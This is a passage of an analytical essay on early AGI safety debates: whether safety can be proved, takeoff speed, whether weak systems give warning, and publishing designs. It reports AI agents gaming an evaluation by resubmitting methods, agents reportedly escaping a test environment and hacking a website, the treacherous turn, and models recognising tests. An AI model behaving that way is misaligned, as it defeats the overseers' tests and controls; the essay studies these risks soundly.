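In 2006 Legg argued on his blog that nobody could prove an AI to be Friendly, and he sketched a proof of this. According to a 2016 post on the blog Nintil, "in the end it wasn't solid". A reader of that post took Legg's main idea to be that proving an AI both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, which is impossible for reasons like those behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.

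Legg did prove a result about power in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, a June 2006 paper on programs that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. He counted a predictor as able to learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

Every predictor fails on some sequence, because another program can run the predictor and always output the opposite of its prediction. That program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

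Legg used this result to show a limit on what can be proved. Suppose that, for some very large *n*, there were a proof that a particular program can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. A short search program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first such proof and print its predictor. The search program would need only some fixed code and the number *n*, and even a million takes only 20 binary digits to write. It would be a short description of a predictor that, by the earlier result, has no short description. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimated that, for reasonable formal systems, such proofs become impossible when *n* is around 1,000.

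He concluded that beyond some point researchers would have to develop general prediction algorithms mainly by experiment. This agrees with what Goertzel and Wang expected, but it concerns how powerful a program is, not whether it is safe. Nintil's reader suggested avoiding this limit by taking an AI's power as given and proving that if it is powerful, it is safe. The reader's example was MIRI's proofs about idealised agents that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The agents can read each other's source code, and MIRI's researchers proved that an agent of this kind cooperates with its own copy. Nintil's author replied that a big gap remained between simple agents in simple games and a whole AGI.

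Some safety proofs do not depend on how powerful the system is. For example, a proof can show that a pump never exceeds 50 units, however intelligent the sender of its requests is.

### Rice's theorem and programs designed for proof

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

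*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied similar reasoning to harm. If a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people, someone could give it a program that first runs another program, T, and then does something harmful. This combined program does harm only if T finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes, so no such checker can exist.

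People can still prove that particular programs are safe. Engineers can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs it proves safe. They can also write programs to make a proof possible, as Yudkowsky said chip designers do. Proving anything about the pump would be harder if its four lines were mixed up with a million others that could all change `remaining`.

Alfonseca and colleagues accepted that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they thought it could not work for a superintelligence, which could simulate any other program and would take the state of the world as its input. That claim goes further than their theorem. An operating system can also run any program that fits in the computer's memory, yet engineers have proved that the core of one, the seL4 kernel, follows its specification, and they did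 not have to predict what every program running on it would do.

Another of their examples has turned out to support the opposite view, that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in the cases people care about. A busy beaver is the program of a given size, for a very simple kind of computer, that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In 2016 the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rivals were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a proof that a computer checked.

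Many people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its code to remove any constraint. He answered, in a passage quoted in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, that people ought to study a challenge in the best available technical detail before declaring it impossible. Rice's theorem does not settle the matter either way, but it does make the method of construction important. This puts present-day AI at a disadvantage, because developers adjust a language model's billions of numbers to produce good answers, not to make proofs easier.

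### Defining "safe" and modelling the world

Goertzel thought a proof would be hard to use even if the mathematics worked. He wrote in 2010 that someone might prove that AGIs with a certain design are guaranteed to achieve some goal G, but that people did not know how to turn everyday ideas of safety or Friendliness into a mathematically precise G. In 2006 he had tried to clarify Friendliness with three values, "Joy, Growth and Freedom", but these are about as hard to define as Friendliness.

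Goertzel and Pitt illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary man, Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be non-violent. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition would exclude killing Martians from humanity's values because Bob aspires to be non-violent. Goertzel had proposed an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, which looks for a compact, consistent set of values close to those people hold collectively. It would also exclude killing Martians, but because presumably few people want to. If most people had both Bob's desire and his aspiration, the two definitions of humanity's values might give opposite answers, and no proof could establish which was right.

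Engineers can avoid some of this by proving something narrower, such as that a machine never uses more than a certain amount of memory or never opens a particular network connection. Such properties are useful and much easier to define. But the Singularity Institute wanted a proof that an AGI would not cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows a set of narrow properties that would together guarantee that.

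Goertzel objected that mathematical computers do not exist in the physical world. A proof about a real computer has to rely on some theory of physics, and physicists sometimes revise their theories radically. He added that no proof could rule out an alien race waiting to come down and eat everyone once humanity reaches an IQ of 333.

A proof about how an AI behaves does not have to account for aliens, which matter only if the proof is supposed to show that the future will go well. The point about physics is more serious, because a superintelligent machine might search for the unusual conditions in which its makers' model of physics is wrong. Changes in physics rarely upset ordinary engineering; for example, bridges designed with Newton's laws stayed up after relativity replaced those laws.

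Computer security already has examples of hardware violating the assumptions a proof depends on. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues found that a program could change data it had no permission to alter by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells, which caused electrical disturbances that flipped bits in that data. The attack relies only on known physics, but it invalidates any proof that assumes memory keeps its contents until a program changes them.

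The world is also hard to predict, even for people who know its physical laws. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combined this limit with Gödel's and concluded that an agent that follows an algorithm has no universal way to verify how far ahead it can predict. The forecasting limit would apply to a safety proof that depends on foreseeing the distant effects of an AI's actions, but it might not apply to a proof about what the AI will refuse to do.

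### GOLEM and unpredictable minds

Goertzel then asked whether anyone could prove, given reasonable assumptions about definitions and physics, that an AGI would never stray too far from its original goal. He thought such a proof might be possible for one of his own designs, GOLEM (the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-architecture).

GOLEM is a framework that surrounds another AI program and controls how it improves. One component scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the system's goal. Another searches for new programs that could run the system, and a third uses records of the past to predict what would happen under each one. A control program then installs the one with the best predicted score. To keep the goal stable, the designers prevent the system from changing the control program or the scoring component, but let it improve the rest. Each new version is therefore judged by the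 original goal before it is installed.

Goertzel called this "a possible path to a provably safe AGI", and in 2010 he thought it was closer to one than anything the Institute had made public. But he considered it far too wasteful to build, because the system would have to search through an enormous number of programs and forecast the results of running each one. A proof would also depend on having the right goal, accurate forecasts, and hardware that kept the fixed parts from changing.

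He strongly suspected that any AGI running on realistic computers would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He said neuroscience, his practical design work and his theory of GOLEM all suggested this. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, offered a related critique based on complex systems, in which many simple parts that exchange messages and adapt can together behave chaotically.

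Unpredictability is a smaller obstacle than Goertzel suggested, because people can prove limits on behaviour they cannot predict. No one can foresee all the moves of a strong chess program, but its programmers can prove that it makes only legal ones, because the rules of chess are short and exact. Goertzel's objection has more force against a proof that an AGI will always pursue a broad goal, because whether it does so depends on all its choices and their effects.

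Some critics thought an unproven but practical safety method was the better bet. In the post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a co-author expected messy designs such as OpenCog to arrive before a provably Friendly one. They compared a strategy with a 10% chance of achieving complete safety to one with a 40% chance of achieving a 40% promise of safety, or 16% overall.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody at the Institute was trying to achieve perfect safety. They were trying to stop the risks of self-modification from adding up, which looked possible to him because a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment. He said that designers who were content with a 40% chance would never study the problem closely enough to discover that their real chance was about zero. His argument is a good reason to work out a plan in detail, but the figure of zero was his own judgement,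 which he did not derive in the reply.

A cryptography researcher who mostly took Yudkowsky's side pointed out that proofs can also be wrong. The researcher knew of a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it for a thesis. A proof checker would catch an invalid step of this kind, but not a false assumption or a theorem about the wrong thing.

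### Löb's theorem and an agent's successors

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to prove that each new version of itself would keep its goals, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult.

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system T that includes basic arithmetic. It states that, for any statement S, if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can prove S. T therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. If S is a contradiction, the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is another of Gödel's results.

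Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and that is deciding whether to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot predict everything the successor will do, and there would be little point in building a successor it could predict that well. It knows only that the successor will prove each action safe in T before taking it. To approve the successor, the agent therefore has to prove that any action that can be proved safe in T really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe itself.

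The agent can build a successor that uses a weaker system, because T can prove that some weaker systems are reliable. But that successor will need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation loses a little reasoning power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Finding a good rule for agents that modify themselves and reason with probabilities remained an open problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, covered the subject in a section called "Vingean Reflection", named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had noticed how hard it is to predict characters more intelligent than their author.

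Löb's theorem blocks arguments in which an agent trusts its successor because it trusts the successor's proofs. It does not affect a proof about the successor's code that doesn't rely on the successor's reasoning. If a new version of the pump chose requests much more intelligently but kept the same four lines, the old proof would still apply. The theorem is a greater problem for Yudkowsky's plan because he wanted the successor's good behaviour to come from its goals and judgement rather than from a fixed barrier that a superintelligence might get around.

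Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, suggested accepting a very small chance of error between one generation of AGI and the next. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier puts random questions to a much stronger prover. If a false claim has at most an even chance of surviving each question, its chance of surviving twenty is less than one in a million. The method is attractive for checking an advanced AI because the verifier can be less intelligent than the prover. But before Carlson's procedure can begin, someone must express the AI's behaviour and the desired property in mathematical form.

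### The impossibility results of 2025 and 2026

Two recent results appear to show that nobody can prove an AGI safe. Both depend heavily on their definitions.

In September 2025, Panigrahy and Sharan proved in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

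The proof uses a program, G, that queries the AI, A, about whether G always stops. If A answers yes, G loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. If A is safe, it cannot answer yes, because that would make G loop forever and the answer false. So G stops, and anyone who trusts A can work this out by following the same short argument. A person can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI.

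The mathematics is sound, but "safe" here means something like "never wrong". A system that told no falsehoods could meet this definition and still kill people. The definition of AGI is also so strict that it excludes a system that beats people at everything except a puzzle about itself. A second AI that trusted the first could solve the puzzle as easily as a person could, so the result does not show a special human ability. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions could still be useful in practice.

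Panigrahy and Sharan used more modest terms in the conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replacing "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". This version also has a theorem closer to the ordinary meaning of safety, about an AI that checks whether other programs ever enter states that someone has defined as harmful. If the AI always finishes, never enters such a state itself, and is accurate and trusted, then it must fail on some program that a person can handle. Training the AI to handle that program does not remove the limit, because someone can write a new one for the improved AI. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities, even when those probabilities may be off by as much as 0.25. They acknowledge that these are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting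 problems.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AGIs from outside while being infallible, complete (approving every safe system) and fast enough to use. For programs with unlimited inputs, the obstacles are Rice's theorem and Gödel's.

Real computers have finite memory, so a program running without new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and a checker can in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita reports that Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to make alignment decidable by restricting AGI to finite systems that always halt. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, so checking even one small machine this way can be infeasible. And if the guarantee has to cover finite machines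 of every size, a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a general method.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. A second AGI cannot solve this by supervising the first, since it would need a supervisor too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour in any meaningful way, and that such a system is narrow, not general.

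This conclusion is stronger than the theorems justify. They show that no method can verify every system, but the paper itself allows that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment. A designer could also let a system change itself only when it supplies a proof that the new version keeps some property, an approach engineers call proof-carrying code. The program that checks such proofs can be small and simple, so it does not need an AGI to supervise it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method and counts it as a sacrifice, because the system gives up some generality, speed or exactness. The method would indeed reject some safe changes that nobody can prove safe. The theorems do not show whether an AGI could do without those changes, which is a practical question.

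### Guaranteed safe AI and machine-written proofs

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues revived the idea of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They proposed that developers build a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. These three parts correspond to the three needs on Goertzel and Pitt's list. They were more flexible than the debaters of 2010, accepting guarantees that limit the probability of harm as well as absolute ones. Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, which aimed to use AI to help build the models and proofs.

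When the early AGI researchers were debating this, proofs about software were extremely laborious. Verifying the seL4 kernel, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. A method that needed that much skilled work could not keep up with ordinary programming, let alone with AI.

The clearest progress since then is that AI systems can now write mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean, so a computer can check them. An early example was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which in July 2024 solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. A claim that a program meets its specification is also a mathematical statement, so AI can write proofs about software in the same way.

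People therefore no longer have to write every proof themselves or trust the AI that writes them. If the checker accepts a proof, it does not matter whether its author was careless or dishonest. This also helps with Yudkowsky's worry about relying on a machine more intelligent than its makers, as long as people can read the statement the machine proved and confirm that it is the one they wanted proved.

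This progress mainly supplies the mathematics, one of the three things a safety proof needs, and it helps more with conventional software than with AI models. People can read the code of conventional software, while a language model's behaviour depends on numbers it learned in training. Verifying software could still make AI safer by removing bugs that a model might exploit to escape its restrictions or that a thief might use to steal the model.

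The progress helps much less with the specification. "Does not harm people" has no exact meaning, unlike "no memory errors", which programmers agreed on how to define long ago. An AI can suggest definitions, but someone has to decide whether they capture what people care about, which is the difficulty Goertzel raised in 2010. A proof about code also doesn't supply a model of the world. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and a proof about an AGI would need further assumptions about the people, companies and other machines the AGI deals with.

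## Would early systems give warning?

Without a proof of safety, AGI developers have to rely on what they learn from earlier, weaker systems. This works only if those systems fail in ways that people can see and survive. Goertzel expected that they would, and Yudkowsky was already trying to change his mind in 2000.

### Two expectations about speed

In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, a mailing-list message of 24 October 2000, Yudkowsky reported that he and Goertzel had traded comments on Friendly AI but would wait to discuss it more fully until each had read more of the other's design. He wrote that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that became more intelligent slowly and "still operates within the context of a human economy". Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

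Goertzel could have prepared for a sudden jump in ability without changing his forecast, as engineers build a bridge to carry more than they expect, but he would have had to give up much more. The engineers only need extra steel, which costs much less than a collapse. If ability might jump, running an early system is itself dangerous, so the main precaution is not to run it. That would end the experiments from which Goertzel hoped to learn.

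Much of the debate therefore depends on how quickly ability rises. Experiments on weak systems are a safe way to learn if it rises slowly, and a builder who refuses to do them gives up the best evidence available. But if ability jumps, the first experiment may go too badly for anyone to run another.

In 2010 Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before gradual progress had produced an AGI of obviously human-level intelligence. His plan allowed for rapid progress after that point. It required only a long period of gradual progress beforehand, during which people could study weak systems, and a clear sign at the end of that period. The plan would fail if the period was short, or if people missed or ignored the sign.

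The same idea explains why Goertzel and Pitt wanted researchers to start soon. They argued in 2012 that an AGI design would take longer to develop with the computers and programming tools of the time than with those available ten years later. If computing speed doubles every two years, the same program will run 32 times faster after ten years. Researchers who start early meet each level of ability while progress is still slow, so work on ethics has a better chance of keeping up.

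The argument is sound but incomplete, because early success also attracts money and talent, which speed up the work. Goertzel and Pitt also admitted that nobody had experimented with an AI that improves itself. They thought it might run into unforeseen bottlenecks, and called comparisons with nuclear chain reactions "more poetic than scientific".

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

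Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose engineers would use each improved tool to design better versions of the others. The company plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

He then described a real team that had come close to trying it. Douglas Engelbart understood by 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with a head start could outpace everyone else, this one should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why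 a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would do any better alone.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did little to improve the people who were designing them. A mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't change the engineer's brain, so each round of improvement adds little to the next. An AI that redesigned itself would become a better designer. Yudkowsky used "recursivity" to mean how quickly a competitor can turn what it produces into a means of producing more. He thought recursivity and the advantage past winners have in later rounds largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson did not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage than teams of people with tools.

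Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead. A leader gains more when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and less when information leaks, competitors share standards, or firms need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added, for example, that an AI that seized poorly defended computers across the internet might then defend them against other AIs.

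Hanson also expected very rapid change. In other writing from 2008, he suggested that the world economy, which was doubling about every 15 years, might one day double every few weeks. But he thought many firms and machines would share in the growth. Early in the history of life, one form seems to have eliminated every other. The shifts to farming and industry were much less one-sided, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors.

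The main disagreement was therefore over whether one system would pull ahead or many would improve together, which affects how much warning people get. When many systems have similar abilities and one goes wrong, the others can resist it and other builders can learn from the failure. If a single system pulls ahead inside one laboratory, outsiders may notice nothing until its makers have lost control. Even in Hanson's version, an economy that doubles every few weeks would leave little time for Goertzel's research programme.

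Today's AI industry looks more like the one Hanson described. Several companies have systems of similar ability, copy one another's methods, and depend on other firms for chips and electricity. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how such systems would acquire their abilities. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts by hand, whereas current models gain knowledge through a general learning method. None of this settles the dispute about self-improvement, because Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens when AI takes over the research behind these systems, and until recently people did nearly all of it.

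### Have weak systems come first?

Goertzel's case holds only if weak general systems arrive well before strong ones and what people learn from the weak ones remains true of the strong ones.

So far, weak systems have come first. AI companies have released a long series of models, most of them somewhat more capable than the last, and researchers have found and studied many failures in them. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could complete. METR found the results consistent with progress roughly on trend. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks.

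The same evaluation suggests that people could miss a jump in capability. METR's tasks were too easy to find the upper limit of the model's ability, so METR also based its judgement on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. If a later model were far above the trend, tests like these might not show by how much.

Mythos 5's abilities were also uneven. It completed tasks that earlier models had failed, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. A system that is far better than people at some things and worse at others may become dangerous without giving the obvious sign that Goertzel expected.

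MIRI still argues that AI will move quickly past human ability. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in board games and in predicting the structure of proteins. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, started from scratch and took three days to beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

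Go is an unusually favourable case because it has exact rules and a computer can score millions of practice games automatically. Most of the work people do gives slower and less certain feedback, and general ability has risen over years. But particular abilities can still arrive unexpectedly. In a review of the year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability in its Mythos model that matched a nation state's. Steady average progress is not very reassuring if it includes a dangerous ability that nobody planned for.

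People also have to recognise a warning when they get one. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

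METR published a longer study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. In 2010 Goertzel had imagined humanity studying early systems and then deciding together what to do. In this case only a small number of people could see the evidence. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how serious a warning it was.

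### Do the lessons carry over?

Even a long series of weak systems is of limited use if strong ones behave differently. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some of the best evidence that experiments can teach lasting lessons, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and assigned a team of five AI agents to reduce each one.

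Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model with about two to seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each training run could last about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on several tests, and the agent tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade agents from using the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model, and required them to preserve the small model's general abilities.

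For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also worked on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements also held when Chen and colleagues tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They found that agents needed several different tests to work on, because methods developed against only one did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents had an advantage, because they could revise their methods many times and the researchers could not.

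Another of their experiments is closer to the problem that worried Yudkowsky: how to make a system safe when it is more capable than anything its makers have studied. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the early version's score to 65% on an automated audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

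The two models differed little in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many tests. But small steps might be enough if each generation can help align the next. Errors could build up from one generation to the next, as Yudkowsky feared they would when an AI rewrites itself. People can reduce this danger by testing every generation and correcting the errors they find, as Goertzel proposed, but the success of this approach depends heavily on what the tests can detect.

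Chen and colleagues describe several limits of their agents. The agents need a test to work on, and some failures have none because they were "too minor in weaker models to justify evaluation". Those failures might become dangerous in a stronger model. Others might appear only when a system works on its own for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour of training. Safety could then improve more slowly than ability. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last when developers then train a model extensively for other tasks.

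A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported depended on cheating that the monitor had caught. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might manipulate the tests that people use to decide whether a model is safe.

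Yudkowsky's example of the molecular smiley faces points to a more basic limit, which is that a weak system reveals only the mistakes it can make. Bostrom's treacherous turn would be worse, because experiments on a system that deliberately behaved well while it was weak would give people false confidence.

Developers already rely on lessons from earlier models carrying over to later ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in its current ones. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The claim is reasonable when a new model closely resembles the old ones, but past experience offers little protection if abilities increase suddenly.

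In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

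If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, present models are safe mainly because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that protection will disappear as models improve, though good behaviour might carry over from one generation to the next. Anyone who concludes from the lack of catastrophes so far that the training methods work may be crediting those methods for the models' inability to do harm.

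Early systems have nevertheless given some of the warning that Goertzel expected. Thompson (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that in July 2026 agents made by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. Developers can train later models not to do such things, but they cannot yet test whether that training would still work in a system capable enough to hide what it was doing.

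### Current estimates of an intelligence explosion

The trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011. It was due to return to the question with a new panel in October 2026, according to a notice on the page for *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Two of the four panellists, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, also discussed it with Patel in November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

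Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly on whether AI could improve very rapidly through better software alone. In this scenario, companies have a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. AI systems find more efficient ways to use both, which produces better AI systems that find further improvements. Erdil said the process would have to continue through many factors of ten before it fizzled out, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

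The answer is very uncertain, partly because it depends on how much harder each improvement in AI is to find than the last. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the first doubling of its efficiency takes a year, and that each doubling makes it twice as fast at research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long. Ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times more efficient, then take less than four years. If each takes three times as much work, the same ten doublings take more than 110 years. Nobody knows the real figure, and it might change along the way. A fixed stock of computers also limits how many experiments even very fast researchers can run.

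Erdil thought the evidence did not justify much confidence in an intelligence explosion and put the chance of one in the next three years at 10 to 20%. In Patel's summary, Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo sees a chance of more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to speed up after that, probably by a lot, and thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

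According to Patel, both men agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either one warranted a serious plan. Even Erdil's lowest figure, a one-in-ten chance within three years, is high enough to justify preparing for the fast case without believing it is likely. Yudkowsky had asked Goertzel in 2000 to prepare on the same basis.

Other forecasts vary widely. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and answers readers who doubt it, including one who uses AI every day at work and sees no sign of it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more alarmed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. These are personal judgements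 about a process nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also discussed how much people can infer from current AIs mostly seeming nice. Christiano thinks today's methods, such as stopping models from gaming their tests and building better systems to grade their work, will help for the next few generations. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He describes a hope that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion, when people would have the least time to check it.

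## Does publishing designs and code make AGI safer?

Early systems can reveal dangers only if people can examine them. Hibbard and Goertzel wanted anyone to be able to study an AGI's design and code, and Goertzel ran OpenCog as an open-source project. Many people around the Singularity Institute feared that a published design would eventually reach someone who would run it without precautions.

### Hibbard's case for open source

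At AGI-08, Hibbard argued that publishing AI designs would discourage corruption, let more people look for errors and make political cooperation easier.

Hibbard's argument about corruption starts from people's dependence on specialists. Voters depend on officials and shareholders depend on executives, who may serve their own interests instead, so voters and shareholders need to see what they are doing. Hibbard thought that the designers and funders of a superhuman AI would be acting for all of humanity, whether they wanted to or not. The law did not treat them that way, and with so much at stake they would be strongly tempted to put their own interests first. If they had to publish the design, outsiders could check whose interests it served.

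Hibbard did not expect a proof of safety, so he thought the next best protection was to have as many intelligent people as possible search the design for flaws. Openness would help even if somebody found a proof, because proposed proofs often contain errors that other mathematicians notice only after publication. A large community could also check that the actual program met the conditions the proof assumed.

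Hibbard expected a fierce political argument about AI and hoped that open designs would set a cooperative tone, since the public would know that experts they trusted could inspect them. His evidence was his experience with Vis5D, which he released in 1989 and calls the first open-source system for 3-D visualization. Nothing he had feared came true. Its users were generous and helpful, while people who used a proprietary system in one of his university's departments distrusted one another. Hibbard called this evidence anecdotal. It is also a poor guide to AGI, because nobody can use visualization software to seize power.

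Hibbard accepted that people had arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but thought AI was different. Such weapons can only kill and harm, so the elites who control them have reasons not to use them, because a war would destroy much of what their countries produce and undermine their legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would grow more powerful, and could use the AI to stop anyone else from developing one. This is a good reason not to trust a small group with AGI, but it doesn't follow that everyone should have it. A machine that can do most intellectual work could also help its users design the weapons whose details Hibbard thought people were right to keep secret.

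He recognised that malicious or incompetent people might build harmful AIs from a public design. He argued that benign and competent people should get ahead of them, and that the good AIs should then restrain the bad ones. He expected this to work because progress would be gradual up to human level and democratic governments controlled far more technology than anyone else. But if everyone starts from the same design, the well-meaning builders need a large advantage in money and computers, and they use up some of that advantage whenever they stop to make their system safer.

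### Goertzel and Pitt on closed groups

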